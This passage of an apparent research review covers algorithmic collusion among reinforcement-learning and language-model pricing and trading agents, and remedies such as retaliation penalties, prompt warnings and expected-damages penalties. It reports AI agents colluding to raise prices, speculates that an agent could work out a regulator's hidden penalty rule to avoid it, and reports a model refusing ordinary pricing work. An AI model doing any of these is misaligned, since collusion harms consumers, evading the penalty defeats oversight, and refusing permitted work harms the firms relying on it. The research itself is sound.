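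But a Q-learner compares prices within one situation, not complete pricing rules. The penalty depends on the whole rule, so in any round it is the same whichever price the agent picks. Subtracting a constant from every cell leaves the ranking of prices unchanged, as stated in the proof. If a retaliating rule was the best reply to the rival without the penalty, it therefore still has the highest value in every situation with the penalty, and the update gives the agent no reason to leave it at any $\lambda$. The final step of the proof doesn't appear to be valid for the Q-learners in the experiments, though it would be for an agent that searches over whole pricing rules.

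### What happened in the simulated markets

Sivachandran and Paleja trained pairs of Q-learners in the standard market for three million rounds, with 20 runs for each setting. Their appendix gives the unit cost as zero, but the reported prices match the usual cost of 1. Without CURB, the two agents' prices averaged 1.81 and 1.82, and the profit-based index was 0.88. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, one agent ended at the competitive price of 1.473 in every run, the other averaged 1.475, and the index was 0.003. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowered the index to 0.002. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 reduced collusion only partially, and 0.05 made little difference.

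Neither component was enough alone. At $\lambda=0.2$, the penalty alone lowered the index only part of the way, and the invented experiences alone left it near the baseline. Sivachandran and Paleja also forced one agent to cut its price after training. In the baseline, the rival cut its price too, and both prices recovered within a few rounds. When both agents had trained with only the penalty, at $\lambda=0.5$, the rival did not respond, but the first agent still returned to its earlier price. The penalty therefore removed the reaction it targets, but this was not enough to restore competition.

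It is less clear why a penalty as small as 0.2 should work, because collusion remains more profitable than competition even after the penalty. An agent that earned the full monopoly profit of 1 and incurred the maximum penalty of 0.2 would still have 0.8, compared with a scaled competitive profit of 0.66.

A likelier explanation is that the penalty disturbs learning. In each round it lowers the value of only the cell the agent has just used. When recent play looks retaliatory, the agent's recent prices lose value relative to prices it hasn't tried recently, so it switches to those. CURB would then act partly as a source of extra exploration, which Abada and co-authors found can prevent collusion. A control run with penalties of the same size at random times would show how much of the effect depends on measuring retaliation.

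The penalty also reduced collusion in other settings, though not uniformly. With three firms and 20 million rounds, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 only partly reduced collusion, and bringing the index near zero required 0.5. Deep Q-networks trained for a million rounds colluded substantially less at every penalty tested. A penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, instead of total variation distance also reduced collusion, but by less at the same $\lambda$.

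In the Cournot market, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 brought the index to zero, while giving agents only noisy information about their rivals' output lowered it part of the way. Two details weaken the Cournot result. The noisy version ran in a market with higher and fluctuating demand. Also, the paper describes a grid of quantities that runs from the monopoly quantity of 50 to the competitive quantity of about 67, so an agent that had learned to overproduce would have had to stop at exactly the competitive level.

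Sivachandran and Paleja also compared CURB with two display rules that an online platform can use to choose which seller to show customers. One rule uses sellers' current prices, and the other also uses their price histories. They trained agents under each rule, then measured their behaviour in the market without it. This modified protocol tests whether any competitive behaviour learned under the rule continues after it is removed, although a platform would normally keep the rule in force.

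| Training condition | Average prices of the two agents | Profit-based index |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Display rule using current prices | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Display rule using price history too | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, $\lambda=0.2$ | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.003 |

CURB does better than both display rules, but by less than the modified protocol might suggest, because the behaviour agents learned under those rules also persisted fairly well. The first rule left one agent pricing below the competitive level and the other well above it. The average price under that rule was about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which the low profit-based index does not reflect.

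### High prices the penalty does not reach

Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee competitive prices. It rules out punishment, but firms could still charge high prices without it. Such prices couldn't last in equilibrium, because a firm should undercut a rival that never reacts, but Q-learners may not reach an equilibrium.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that learning firms can get stuck at a high price. Their firms explore for a limited time and then always charge the price with the highest estimated value. If all estimates start at zero and every firm happens to charge the same high price throughout exploration, no firm learns what undercutting would earn, so the price stays high. The paper gives an explicit positive lower bound on the probability of this. The bound counts only this sequence of events, so it shows that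 the outcome is possible, not that it is common. By the same argument, firms can also get stuck at the competitive price.

Chica and colleagues call one of the resulting strategies naive collusion and show that it is an equilibrium only if the price is already competitive. Agents using it would have a total variation distance of zero, so CURB's penalty would never apply to them, and CURB would have to rely entirely on the invented experiences.

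Generating those experiences requires a demand model, which a firm would have to estimate, whereas CURB uses the true formula in the simulations. Modest errors shouldn't matter much while prices are high. If the designer believes the differentiation parameter is 0.30 when it is really 0.25, the invented cut from 1.925 to 1.66 shows a gain of 14% instead of 22%, so the agent still learns to undercut. The error matters more near the competitive price, because the invented experiences would stop rewarding lower prices at about 1.55 instead of 1.473. More basically, a designer with a good demand model and a good idea of costs could calculate the competitive price and compare the agent's price with it directly. CURB's main attraction over an outcome test is that the penalty needs no such benchmark, but the penalty alone worked only partially.

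The guarantee also covers only two firms. With more, an agent may react to one rival's cut with a price that hurts all its rivals, and the theorem doesn't establish when the largest pairwise distance would detect this. The three-firm runs are encouraging, but they needed a stronger penalty, and a designer would have no formula for choosing its strength.

Finally, every agent in these runs trained with CURB. The penalty on one firm's agent protects the other firm when it cuts its price. A firm that adopted CURB alone would give up its own ability to retaliate while its rival could still do so. Its agent's invented experiences would also be false, since a rival without the penalty may well retaliate against a price cut. Customers might still benefit if the agent undercut anyway, but the adopting firm would bear the cost of any price war that followed.

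### Whether learned collusion rests on punishment

CURB assumes that trained agents keep prices high by threatening each other. Sivachandran and Paleja take this from Calvano's price-war experiment and describe it as a modelling assumption. The audit in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* tests this assumption on 2,048 Q-learning agents, which were trained in 1,024 pairs and then frozen so they could no longer learn. The pairs' price-based index averaged 0.67.

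The audit first examined the return to high prices after a cut. With two frozen pricing tables, each of the 225 possible price pairs determines the next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 cases, all 225 starting pairs lead to the same final price or price cycle. These agents return to their old prices after any disturbance, so the recovery isn't evidence that they are ending a punishment. Some of this comes from the format of the tables, since even pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. The random pairs took nearly three times as long to return.

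The auditors then paired each agent with a scripted opponent that started at a high price and would respond to any cut by charging the competitive price permanently. Agents that had learned to respect threats should have kept their prices up, but 77% undercut this opponent within four rounds and never went back to cooperating. The agents hadn't learned a proper punishment rule, even though their tables could have held one. The auditors wrote two such rules by hand in the same format, and both worked.

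The most important result for CURB's theorem is that in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have earned more with a different strategy against the same partner. Those pairs are not equilibria, so they are not simple penal codes, and the theorem does not apply to them. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their runs reached an equilibrium along the path of play. The auditors read that check as covering a single departure followed by a return to the old strategy, whereas theirs covered any sequence of departures. Stopping training too early does not explain the difference. In five pairs trained to Calvano's stricter stopping rule, the best alternative strategy still gained 10.4% on average, compared with 17.5% in the main population.

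On the auditors' account, prices stay high because the agents never try the strategies that would beat their partner. That alone would suggest that the invented price cuts were the effective part of CURB, yet used without the penalty they left the index near the baseline. The reason may be that an invented round shows a single cut going unanswered, while a real partner reacts and the cut usually loses money. The agents see twenty real rounds for each invented one, so their experience contradicts the invented rounds. Once the penalty has weakened the partner's reactions, a cut becomes profitable and the agents can act on what the invented rounds taught them. This would explain why CURB needs both parts, but it is a conjecture, and nobody has run the audit on agents trained with CURB.

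The audit covers only tabular Q-learning, and some deep-learning agents seem to fit the textbook account better. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained 100 pairs of deep Q-networks in the same market. Their prices settled at about 1.646, or 0.38 on the price-based index. When a rival held its price two grid steps lower for five rounds, the agents lowered theirs by about 0.057, and when it held its price two steps higher, they raised theirs by about 0.099. Tabular agents, by contrast, lower their prices whether the rival raises or cuts its own. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since Banerjee's agents choose moves relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or going one step below. An agent that always matched would follow its rival in both directions even if it had not learned to punish price cuts.

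Banerjee then weakened the punishment from outside the agents. An operator collects temporary commitments from buyers and gives them to a seller that cuts its price far enough, so the seller keeps some customers whatever its rival does next. When the agents trained with this mechanism, prices settled about 6% above the competitive level instead of 12%, which closed 47% of the gap. A qualifying cut that had been unprofitable became profitable. This is the best support for CURB's premise, because reducing the loss from punishment did lower prices here.

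Frick's soft actor-critic agents fall in between. Their learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable in 36% of tests (95% confidence interval 30 to 43%), with one test for each agent in each run. With three firms, the share was 30%. Of the cuts that were unprofitable for one round, 83% were still unprofitable when repeated for five. The percentage alone is a poor measure of punishment, because it was 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and a cut would have gained little even without punishment.

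Where punishment does deter price cuts, CURB would remove that deterrent. Elsewhere, the penalty would have less effect, and so would the incentive to undercut. Frick's agents averaged about 0.3 on the profit-based index, which corresponds to both firms charging roughly 1.56. At that price, the best one-round cut raises a firm's profit for that round by only about 1%, even if the rival never responds (calculated from the demand formula). An agent no longer deterred by retaliation would still have to detect that gain despite the noise in its own learning before it had any reason to lower its price.

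## Penalising high prices, and changing a language model's instructions

CURB works on agents whose reward is a number in a program, but a language-model agent gets its objective in words. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording can change the price it sets. The standard demonstration is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the usual two-firm market.

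### Two prompts with the same goal

Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period the model received a prompt with its unit cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It wrote out its reasoning, revised the notes and chose a price. The agents were not told the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and they could not send messages. The notes replace the memory that a language model lacks between calls. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them.

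Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and included an instruction to explore different strategies. P1 ended with a warning not to undermine profitability. P2 included an invitation to try risky or aggressive experiments and a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs, P2 agents charged 1.689 on average, which is 0.48 on the price-based index. P1 agents charged substantially more, in some runs more than the monopoly price, and their joint profits were close to the monopoly level. Even without P2's hint about undercutting, P1 agents answered yes all 20 times they were asked whether a lower price than the competitor's sells more.

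Fish and colleagues suspected that the P1 agents were setting prices to avoid price wars, since their notes mentioned avoiding them more often. To test whether such plans affect prices, they went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such tests, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Erasing the other notes might alone have caused the rise, but the same procedure with sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038, so the content of the sentences affected the price. The sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by 0.058 under P2 and by only 0.020 under P1, presumably because P1 agents already tended to avoid price wars.

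An increase of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so one implanted sentence does not explain all of P1's effect. But the increase does show that text in the prompt acts as part of the agent's objective even when nobody intended it to. A compliance officer would find no instruction to collude in P1.

A designer also cannot adjust this kind of objective as reliably as a Q-learner's. Making Calvano's agents short-sighted largely stopped them colluding. Fish and colleagues tried to do the same through instructions, telling agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price was 1.685, practically the same as under P2, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. But the instruction was mild, since an agent can slightly prefer earlier profit and still be patient enough to gain from colluding.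 *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that impatience had a much larger effect with GPT-5-mini. Patient agents priced 57% above the benchmark, and short-sighted ones 29% below it.

The problem persists with better models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran P1 with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of 1.79, or 0.70 on the price-based index. Average profit was only 0.43 on the profit-based index. Two firms that both held their price at 1.79 would score about 0.89 on that index, so these agents' prices must have been unequal, unsteady, or at times above the monopoly price.

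Firms may also end up using prompts that lead to collusion but that they did not write. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic procedure rewrote the agents' prompts between rounds. The optimised agents colluded more stably than the originals, and continued to do so in markets they had not trained in. A firm that keeps whichever prompt earns the most in simulation could therefore select for collusion without intending to.

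### Warning the agent, or forbidding collusion

If the wording of a prompt can raise prices, it should also be able to lower them. Garra (2026) tested this and two other remedies in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, so the whole project cost about $100. In an initial replication, prompt P1 again led to higher prices than prompt P2, although fewer runs came near the monopoly price than with GPT-4. Garra then ran each remedy seven times with each prompt.

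| Remedy | Average price, P1 | Price-based index, P1 | P1 runs above the competitive price | Price-based index, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Expected-damages penalty | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |
| Random third seller (different benchmarks) | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | −0.571 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices could lead to penalties. It more than halved the index under P1, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs. Under P2, where prices had been below the competitive level, they were slightly higher with the warning, but seven runs are too few to tell whether the warning caused the increase.

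Two other studies explicitly told agents not to collude. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a prompt to maximise profit and avoid collusion produced an average price of 1.474, almost exactly the competitive price in the standard market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a similar instruction, which did not explain how to avoid collusion, lowered the patient GPT-5-mini agents' price to 1.044. That is 29% below the benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about 1.47. If unit cost was also the usual 1, the agents were selling nearly at cost and earning about a tenth of what competing firms would earn, too little for any firm to keep using them for long.

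So roughly the same request had a partial effect in one experiment, worked in another and overshot badly in a third. The models and prompts differ, and nobody has run all three wordings on one model. For now, a designer who relies on such an instruction has to test it on the exact model the firm will use, and test it again when the model changes. (Researchers have also tried a longer written constitution against collusion in Cournot markets, in combination with monitoring.)

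### A penalty that grows with the overcharge

Garra's second remedy reduces the profit shown to the agent without changing the prompt. It draws on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a cartel sets its prices knowing that an antitrust authority may catch it. According to Garra's summary of the model, fixed fines do not change the cartel's eventual price, while damages proportional to the overcharge lower it. The price falls further as the damages or the chance of detection increase. A fixed fine is the same whether the cartel overcharges by a little or a lot, so it gives the cartel less reason to moderate its price.

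In Garra's version, each firm $i$ builds up a stock of past overcharges $X$, which fades by a tenth each period:

$$X_{i,t}=0.9\,X_{i,t-1}+0.15\,\max(0,\;p_{i,t}-p_N)\,q_{i,t}$$

Here $p_N$ is the competitive price and $q$ the number of units sold. The firm's reported profit is its real profit minus the expected damages, $\tilde\pi_{i,t}=\pi_{i,t}-\phi_t X_{i,t}$, where $\phi$ is the probability of detection:

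$$\phi_t=\min\{1,\;0.02+0.8\max(0,\;\bar z_t-0.2)+0.5\max(0,\;z_t-z_{t-1})\}$$

In this formula, $z$ is the price-based index of the market's average price, and $\bar z$ is its average over the last 25 periods. Detection risk therefore grows when prices have been high for some time and jumps when they rise. It is zero for the first 24 periods. The program subtracts the expected penalty every period instead of drawing at random whether to impose one, which makes the experiment less noisy.

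Suppose both firms charge 1.70 for 50 periods and then return to the competitive price of 1.473. With 100 potential customers, as in Garra's market, the formulas give these figures for each firm.

| Period | Price | Real profit | Detection probability | Stock of overcharges | Penalty | Profit the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 30.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 30.4 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 30.4 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 30.4 |
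| 24 | 1.70 | 30.4 | 0 | 13.6 | 0 | 30.4 |
| 25 | 1.70 | 30.4 | 0.26 | 13.7 | 3.6 | 26.8 |
| 50 | 1.70 | 30.4 | 0.26 | 14.7 | 3.9 | 26.6 |
| 51 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 0.25 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| 60 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 0.10 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 21.8 |

The penalty continues after the overcharging stops, so in period 51 the agents charge the competitive price but earn their lowest profit so far. A language model given 100 periods of history may infer that the loss is temporary, but a simple Q-learner with a one-round memory would partly attribute the loss to the competitive price.

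The table also shows that colluding is still more profitable than competing. If both firms hold one price indefinitely, each ends up with 22.3 per period at the competitive price, 26.9 at 1.65 and 17.4 at the monopoly price (calculated from the same formulas). The penalty therefore makes full monopoly pricing worse than competing, but not collusion at 1.65, which is 0.39 on the index. Garra's agents settled well below that price, at 1.508, perhaps because they weren't good enough at coordinating to find it. A more capable pair might find it, and the penalty as calibrated would not stop them.

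### How far the penalty's success goes

In this experiment, the penalty did better than the warning, with an index of 0.080 against 0.242. Garra reports that the difference between P1 and P2 prices was no longer statistically significant under either remedy. This is weak evidence that the remedies made the agents insensitive to wording, because a real difference can easily fail a significance test with seven runs per prompt. P1 still scored 0.17 higher than P2 under the penalty. Garra describes the estimates as exploratory and the penalty's settings as a calibration, and does not claim the settings are the best ones.

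Over the last 50 periods, the penalty took 4.7% of the P1 agents' profits. It would have taken about 0.2% if every pair had held its price steady at the average of 1.508, so some runs must have had much higher or more erratic prices. Even the P2 agents, which priced 2.8% below the competitive level on average, lost 1.6% of their profits to the penalty.

The agents appeared to keep reacting to each other even though prices were lower. Garra estimated how closely an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Under P1 the coefficient was 0.43 with the penalty and 0.17 without any remedy, although the 0.43 estimate is imprecise. A common theme in the P1 agents' notes was maintaining stable coordination at around 1.47, the competitive price. By contrast, CURB's penalty on its own removed the reaction to a price cut while prices stayed high. On this evidence, a designer can change the price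 without changing the conduct, and a conduct test might flag Garra's agents for following each other's prices even though they charge the competitive price.

Garra also counted how often the agents' plans mentioned price wars: 1,610 times with no remedy, 503 with the warning, 670 with the penalty and 160 with the third seller. The first count appears to come from the 42 runs of the initial replication, whereas each remedy had 14 runs. The averages per run are about 38, 36, 48 and 11, so only the third seller clearly reduced these mentions.

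The model's weights did not change during these runs. The agents only saw lower profits in their market history and adjusted. A keyword search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, and many of the hits for "fine" were words like "refine". But each agent knew its unit cost, price and sales, so it could have calculated its profit before deductions and seen that some was missing. A model that did this could then look for the rule behind the deductions, including the range of prices that avoids them.

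### Adding a third seller

The third remedy added a seller that was not a language model. Each period it charged a random price between 1.428 and 1.518, around the old competitive price. Both original firms then cut their prices sharply, and no run ended above the new competitive price.

The index of −0.367 does not make this the best of the three. Any extra seller lowers prices, whether or not the firms were colluding. When the third seller enters, the competitive price for the two language-model firms falls from 1.473 to 1.389, and the price that maximises their joint profit falls from 1.925 to 1.563. These benchmarks are now much closer together, so a one-cent price difference changes the index 2.6 times as much as before.

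It is unclear why the agents priced below the competitive level, since a firm that does so gives up profit. Some of the drop may reflect poor pricing, because DeepSeek-V3.1 had already priced below that level under P2 with no remedy in place. Garra acknowledges that very low prices are not an ideal target, and that adding a real seller is a much bigger intervention than regulating the existing ones.

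### Rewarding unpredictable prices

For reinforcement learners, Schlechtinger's 2024 dissertation, *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs*, presents a supervising algorithm that does not start from the price. The dissertation uses the simulated market from *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues), where three or five sellers learn with PPO or deep Q-networks over 10,000 episodes of 365 steps. The sellers tended to fall into a repeating cycle of price changes. In the run the dissertation analyses, the cycle took about 12.5 steps, and a simple statistical model could predict the next price with an average error of around 0.03. Schlechtinger reasoned that if an outsider could predict the prices this well, the competing agents probably could too.

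The supervisor therefore scores each agent from 0 (tending towards collusion) to 1 (competitive) and feeds the score into the agent's reward. Unpredictable pricing earns a higher score, which is meant to make agents unsure what their rivals will do next, so that the cycle breaks down. Schlechtinger tried several versions. In one, the supervisor changed the agents' prices directly. In another, the agents trained on the supervisor's reward alone, without profit, and in a third they received that reward only when they made a profit. Schlechtinger concludes that this kind of supervision can reduce convergence to collusive prices.

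Predictability is a doubtful measure of collusion, though. A firm that charges the competitive price every day is completely predictable. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues analysed, the seller responsible for the high prices sets them at random, so nobody can predict its next price. A supervisor that looked only at predictability would penalise the competitive firm and reward the seller keeping prices high. Schlechtinger also checks whether prices are closer to the competitive benchmark than to the monopoly price, but that check depends on having the right benchmark.

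The benchmark in this market is questionable. Schlechtinger and colleagues set the competitive price at 1.01, one cent above cost, and the monopoly price at 1.50. Those figures suit identical products, but the supervisor's first tests used a gentler rule that made a seller's share of customers proportional to 2 minus its price. Under this rule, and using the profit formula as printed, three sellers who each maximise their profit for a single round would charge 1.60 (setting the derivative of $(p_i-1)(2-p_i)/\sum_j(2-p_j)$ to zero), which is higher than the supposed monopoly price. The agents' prices of around 1.83 late in training were still above 1.60, but a supervisor that pushed them to 1.01 would remove nearly all the profit they would earn under competition.

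### Estimating the competitive price

Outside a simulation, someone has to estimate the benchmark from data. If demand follows the logit formula of the standard market, the benchmark depends on unit cost, the firm's share of potential customers and the differentiation parameter $\mu$. A firm knows its own cost and can estimate $\mu$ by changing its price while its rival's price stays the same, because the ratio of its sales to its rival's is $e^{(p_2-p_1)/\mu}$, where $p_1$ is its own price and $p_2$ is its rival's. If $\mu$ is 0.25, a cut of 0.10 from equal prices should give the firm 1.49 times its rival's sales.

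Small errors in the sales data can noticeably change the estimate of $\mu$. A measured ratio of 1.40 instead of 1.49 gives an estimate of about 0.30 instead of 0.25, which is the error that made honest firms look collusive in the earlier example. A firm also rarely sees its rival's sales, or how many people looked at both products and bought neither. The method needs prices that move separately, so colluding agents that hold their prices still, or move them together as many of Garra's did, produce hardly any usable data. In markets for airline seats or hotel rooms, where stock is limited and expires on a fixed date, the competitive price has no simple formula and must be computed numerically, even when demand is fully known.

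If the estimate is too high, firms can overcharge with little penalty. Garra's penalty barely responds until the index passes 0.2, which in the standard market means a price of 1.563. If the regulator believes $\mu$ is 0.30, that threshold rises to a price of about 1.63, which is 0.35 on the true index. If the estimate is too low, firms are penalised for competing. If it is below a firm's cost, the firm can avoid the penalty only by selling at a loss.

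The tolerance of 0.2 is meant to absorb small errors, but it also lets two firms that both charge 1.563 keep about 30% of the extra profit they would get from full collusion, even after the penalty. A designer can narrow the tolerance, but ordinary estimation errors would then cost honest firms money.

The penalty handles changes in cost less well. In the earlier example, where a cost rise takes the competitive price to 1.65, it would eventually take about 10% of each honest firm's profit until somebody updated the benchmark. A firm can also be penalised for its rival's behaviour, because detection depends on the average price in the market. If the rival charges the monopoly price, a firm that maximises its own profit for the round charges about 1.66. Over time, the penalty would take around 18% of that profit, even though the firm is undercutting its rival. The firm could avoid this by cutting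 its price to 1.473, where it accumulates no overcharges. That might be good for customers, but it is a bigger cut than competition would require.

### Training the model itself

The remaining option is to fine-tune a language model (train it further) so that it prices competitively regardless of its prompt. A brief search for papers published since December 2025 found no study of fine-tuning language models to prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports an experiment with steering, which usually means adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

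Such training would have to target collusion specifically. While choosing a model, Fish and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 to set prices for a firm with no competitors. Two of its three runs ended within the first six periods because the model refused to continue, and one of its explanations was that its advice could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. A firm with no competitors cannot collude, so the model's refusals were about pricing in general. Anyone who fine-tunes a model against collusion would need to check that it still sets profitable prices and can tell a competitor's price war from a rise in costs.

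## Constraining the objectives of trading agents

A trading agent chooses whether to buy or sell, how much, and at what price. It rarely knows who placed the other orders, so it has to infer what its rivals are doing from market prices and from the order book, the list of unfilled orders at an exchange. Traders can gain from coordination even when no price is high. A dealer who offers to buy a share at 99.95 and sell it at 100.05 earns the spread of 0.10 on each share it both buys and sells. If every dealer moves to 99.90 and 100.10, they earn twice as much per share while the midpoint stays at 100. Traders with private information can also profit by trading less on what they know, so that the price moves less against them.

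*Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) points out that dealer markets may reach collusion much faster than online shops because they trade so often. At a thousand decisions a second, a million rounds would take about 17 minutes.

### Speculators who hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two speculators who know what an asset is worth before the rest of the market does. In each period they trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, such as an option close to expiry. Each speculator chooses an order $x_i$ and earns $(v-p)\,x_i$, where $v$ is the asset's true value and $p$ its price. Noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, add a random order $u$. A third group of investors ignores news about the asset and simply buys more when it is cheap. A market maker sets the price,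 which is roughly

$$p=\bar v+\lambda\,(x_1+x_2+u)$$

where $\bar v$ is the asset's average value and $\lambda$ measures how far each unit traded moves the price. If the true value is above average by $d$, each speculator wants to buy, but every purchase pushes the price up for both of them. As in Cournot competition, a cartel would restrict quantity. The table follows from these formulas when $\lambda$ is the same in both cases, which is approximately true when the investors who ignore news absorb most of the trading.

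| | Each speculator's order | Average price change | Each speculator's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $d/(3\lambda)$ | $0.67\,d$ | $d^2/(9\lambda)$ |
| Cartel | $d/(4\lambda)$ | $0.50\,d$ | $d^2/(8\lambda)$ |

The cartel trades a quarter less than competing traders would, and the price reflects half of the news instead of two-thirds. The cartel's profit is 12.5% above the competitive level, whereas monopoly profit in the standard pricing market is about 51% above that market's competitive level. The same score on the profit-based index therefore represents a much smaller percentage increase in profit in the trading market.

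Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learners that had 15 possible order sizes and a memory of the previous period's price and asset value. They ran 1,000 sessions per setting, stopping each one once the strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. The agents earned more than they would have under competition whether noise trading was light or heavy, but for different reasons.

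With little noise, the previous price shows fairly clearly how aggressively the speculators traded. The agents learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price change and aggressively after a large one, and their profit-based index averaged about 0.75. To test this response, the researchers disturbed the price with an extra noise trade. A disturbance of 0.25% of an agent's average order had no effect on later trading. Disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker reaction in the period after that. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' memory, the index fell to zero.

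Dou and colleagues call the arrangement an approximate Nash equilibrium because no local deviation is profitable. That check is fairly weak, since a wider search in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found profitable strategies against almost every pair of pricing agents. The memory test is better evidence that these profits depend on reacting to past prices.

With heavy noise, a speculator no longer reacted when the researchers forced the other to trade more aggressively for a period, even though the other made a larger profit at its expense. The aggressive speculator then went back to its usual cautious order. Here the agents were cautious because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

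Suppose a cautious order always earns 5, while an aggressive one either earns 26 or loses 14 with equal probability, for an average of 6. If the agent overestimates the aggressive order after some good luck, it keeps using that order and the estimate comes back down. After bad luck, the estimate may fall below 5. The agent then stops using the order, except when exploring, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. At the study's learning rate of 0.01, random outcomes would typically move the estimate by about 1.4 in either direction (calculated for this single choice), more than the gap of 1 between the two orders' averages. Larger orders are more exposed to noise, so both agents mistakenly abandon them more often, and both profit as a result.

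### Which penalty reaches which route

A penalty on retaliation like CURB's could discourage the first kind of restraint, because those agents trade differently after large price changes. It would not affect the second kind, which involves no retaliation. Making the agents more short-sighted by lowering their discount factor has the same limitation. It reduced excess profits when noise was low but had little effect when noise was high.

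Even the first kind would be harder to penalise in a real market. In this model, each asset is new and its value is independent of the previous asset's value, so an agent has no ordinary reason to react to the previous price. But a real share keeps trading, and its last price contains information about its current value. A conduct test would have to distinguish punishment from sensible use of that information. It would also have to account for false alarms, because an agent that sees a price jump can't tell whether its rival or a noise trader caused it.

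Restricting memory is simpler, and it worked in the low-noise market. But Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity could make over-pruning worse elsewhere. Their memory test doesn't show this, since the index fell to zero, but it covered only a market where over-pruning was already rare.

Regret is more promising because it doesn't depend on why an agent holds back. If both speculators trade at the cartel level, either could raise its average profit by 12.5% by trading 50% more. At an index of 0.75 the gain is only about 3% (both figures calculated from the formulas above), so the measurement would need to be fairly precise. A firm knows its own private information and can estimate how much its orders move the price, so it can work out what a larger order would have earned. Using that calculation in training might correct over-pruning directly. The firm would have a selfish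 reason to do this, at least while its rivals remained cautious.

Agents across a market may also share these errors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, as long as their mistakes are independent. But agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may all be wrong in the same direction.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, disputes the term "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement and that the study's own abstract rules out any agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour and profits, and acknowledge that over-pruning might not count under Calvano's definition. Brown's objection has some merit for over-pruning, which looks more like a shared fault than a conspiracy. But the label doesn't change the effect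 on other investors. In the low-noise market, the two speculators earned about 54 each, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108.

### Dealers and their spreads

*Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) studies the dealers' side of the market. Clients ask several dealers for quotes, and each dealer gives a price at which it will buy and one at which it will sell. A dealer that quotes further from the market price earns more per trade but wins fewer trades, especially if its rivals quote closer. Dealers also have costs for holding inventory, so one that has bought too many shares may offer to sell them at a lower price.

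The competitive benchmark is a Nash equilibrium in these quoting strategies. Cont and Xiong's benchmark for collusion is a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which no dealer can do better without another doing worse. They then gave each dealer a neural network that learned from that dealer's own dealings, without sharing information with the others. The learned spreads were significantly wider than the competitive ones.

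In the model, a quoting strategy is a rule that depends only on the dealer's own inventory. If the learned rules have the same limit, they cannot respond directly to a rival's last quote, and a retaliation penalty would again have little to measure. A related paper, *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022), notes that punishment is hard to identify when dealers cannot see one another's actions. An outcome test could measure the spread directly, but it would need a competitive spread as a benchmark. That benchmark changes with inventory costs and client demand, and in practice dealers also have good reason to widen their spreads together when prices become volatile.

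No published experiment appears to penalize coordinated quoting. The closest is in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), which trained one dealer against a rival in a zero-sum setting. That dealer captured much of the order flow, and average spreads narrowed. Another dealer, with a self-interested objective, also won a dominant market share but reduced the other dealers' rewards less.

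A zero-sum objective removes the reason to coordinate, because two agents can't both gain, but it may push prices too low. If both firms in the standard pricing market maximised their own profit minus their rival's, they would charge 1.25 instead of the competitive 1.473, and each would earn about 45% less than under ordinary competition (calculated from the demand formula). The objective would reward each agent for hurting its competitor, even when that reduced its own firm's profit.

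### Learning not to spoof

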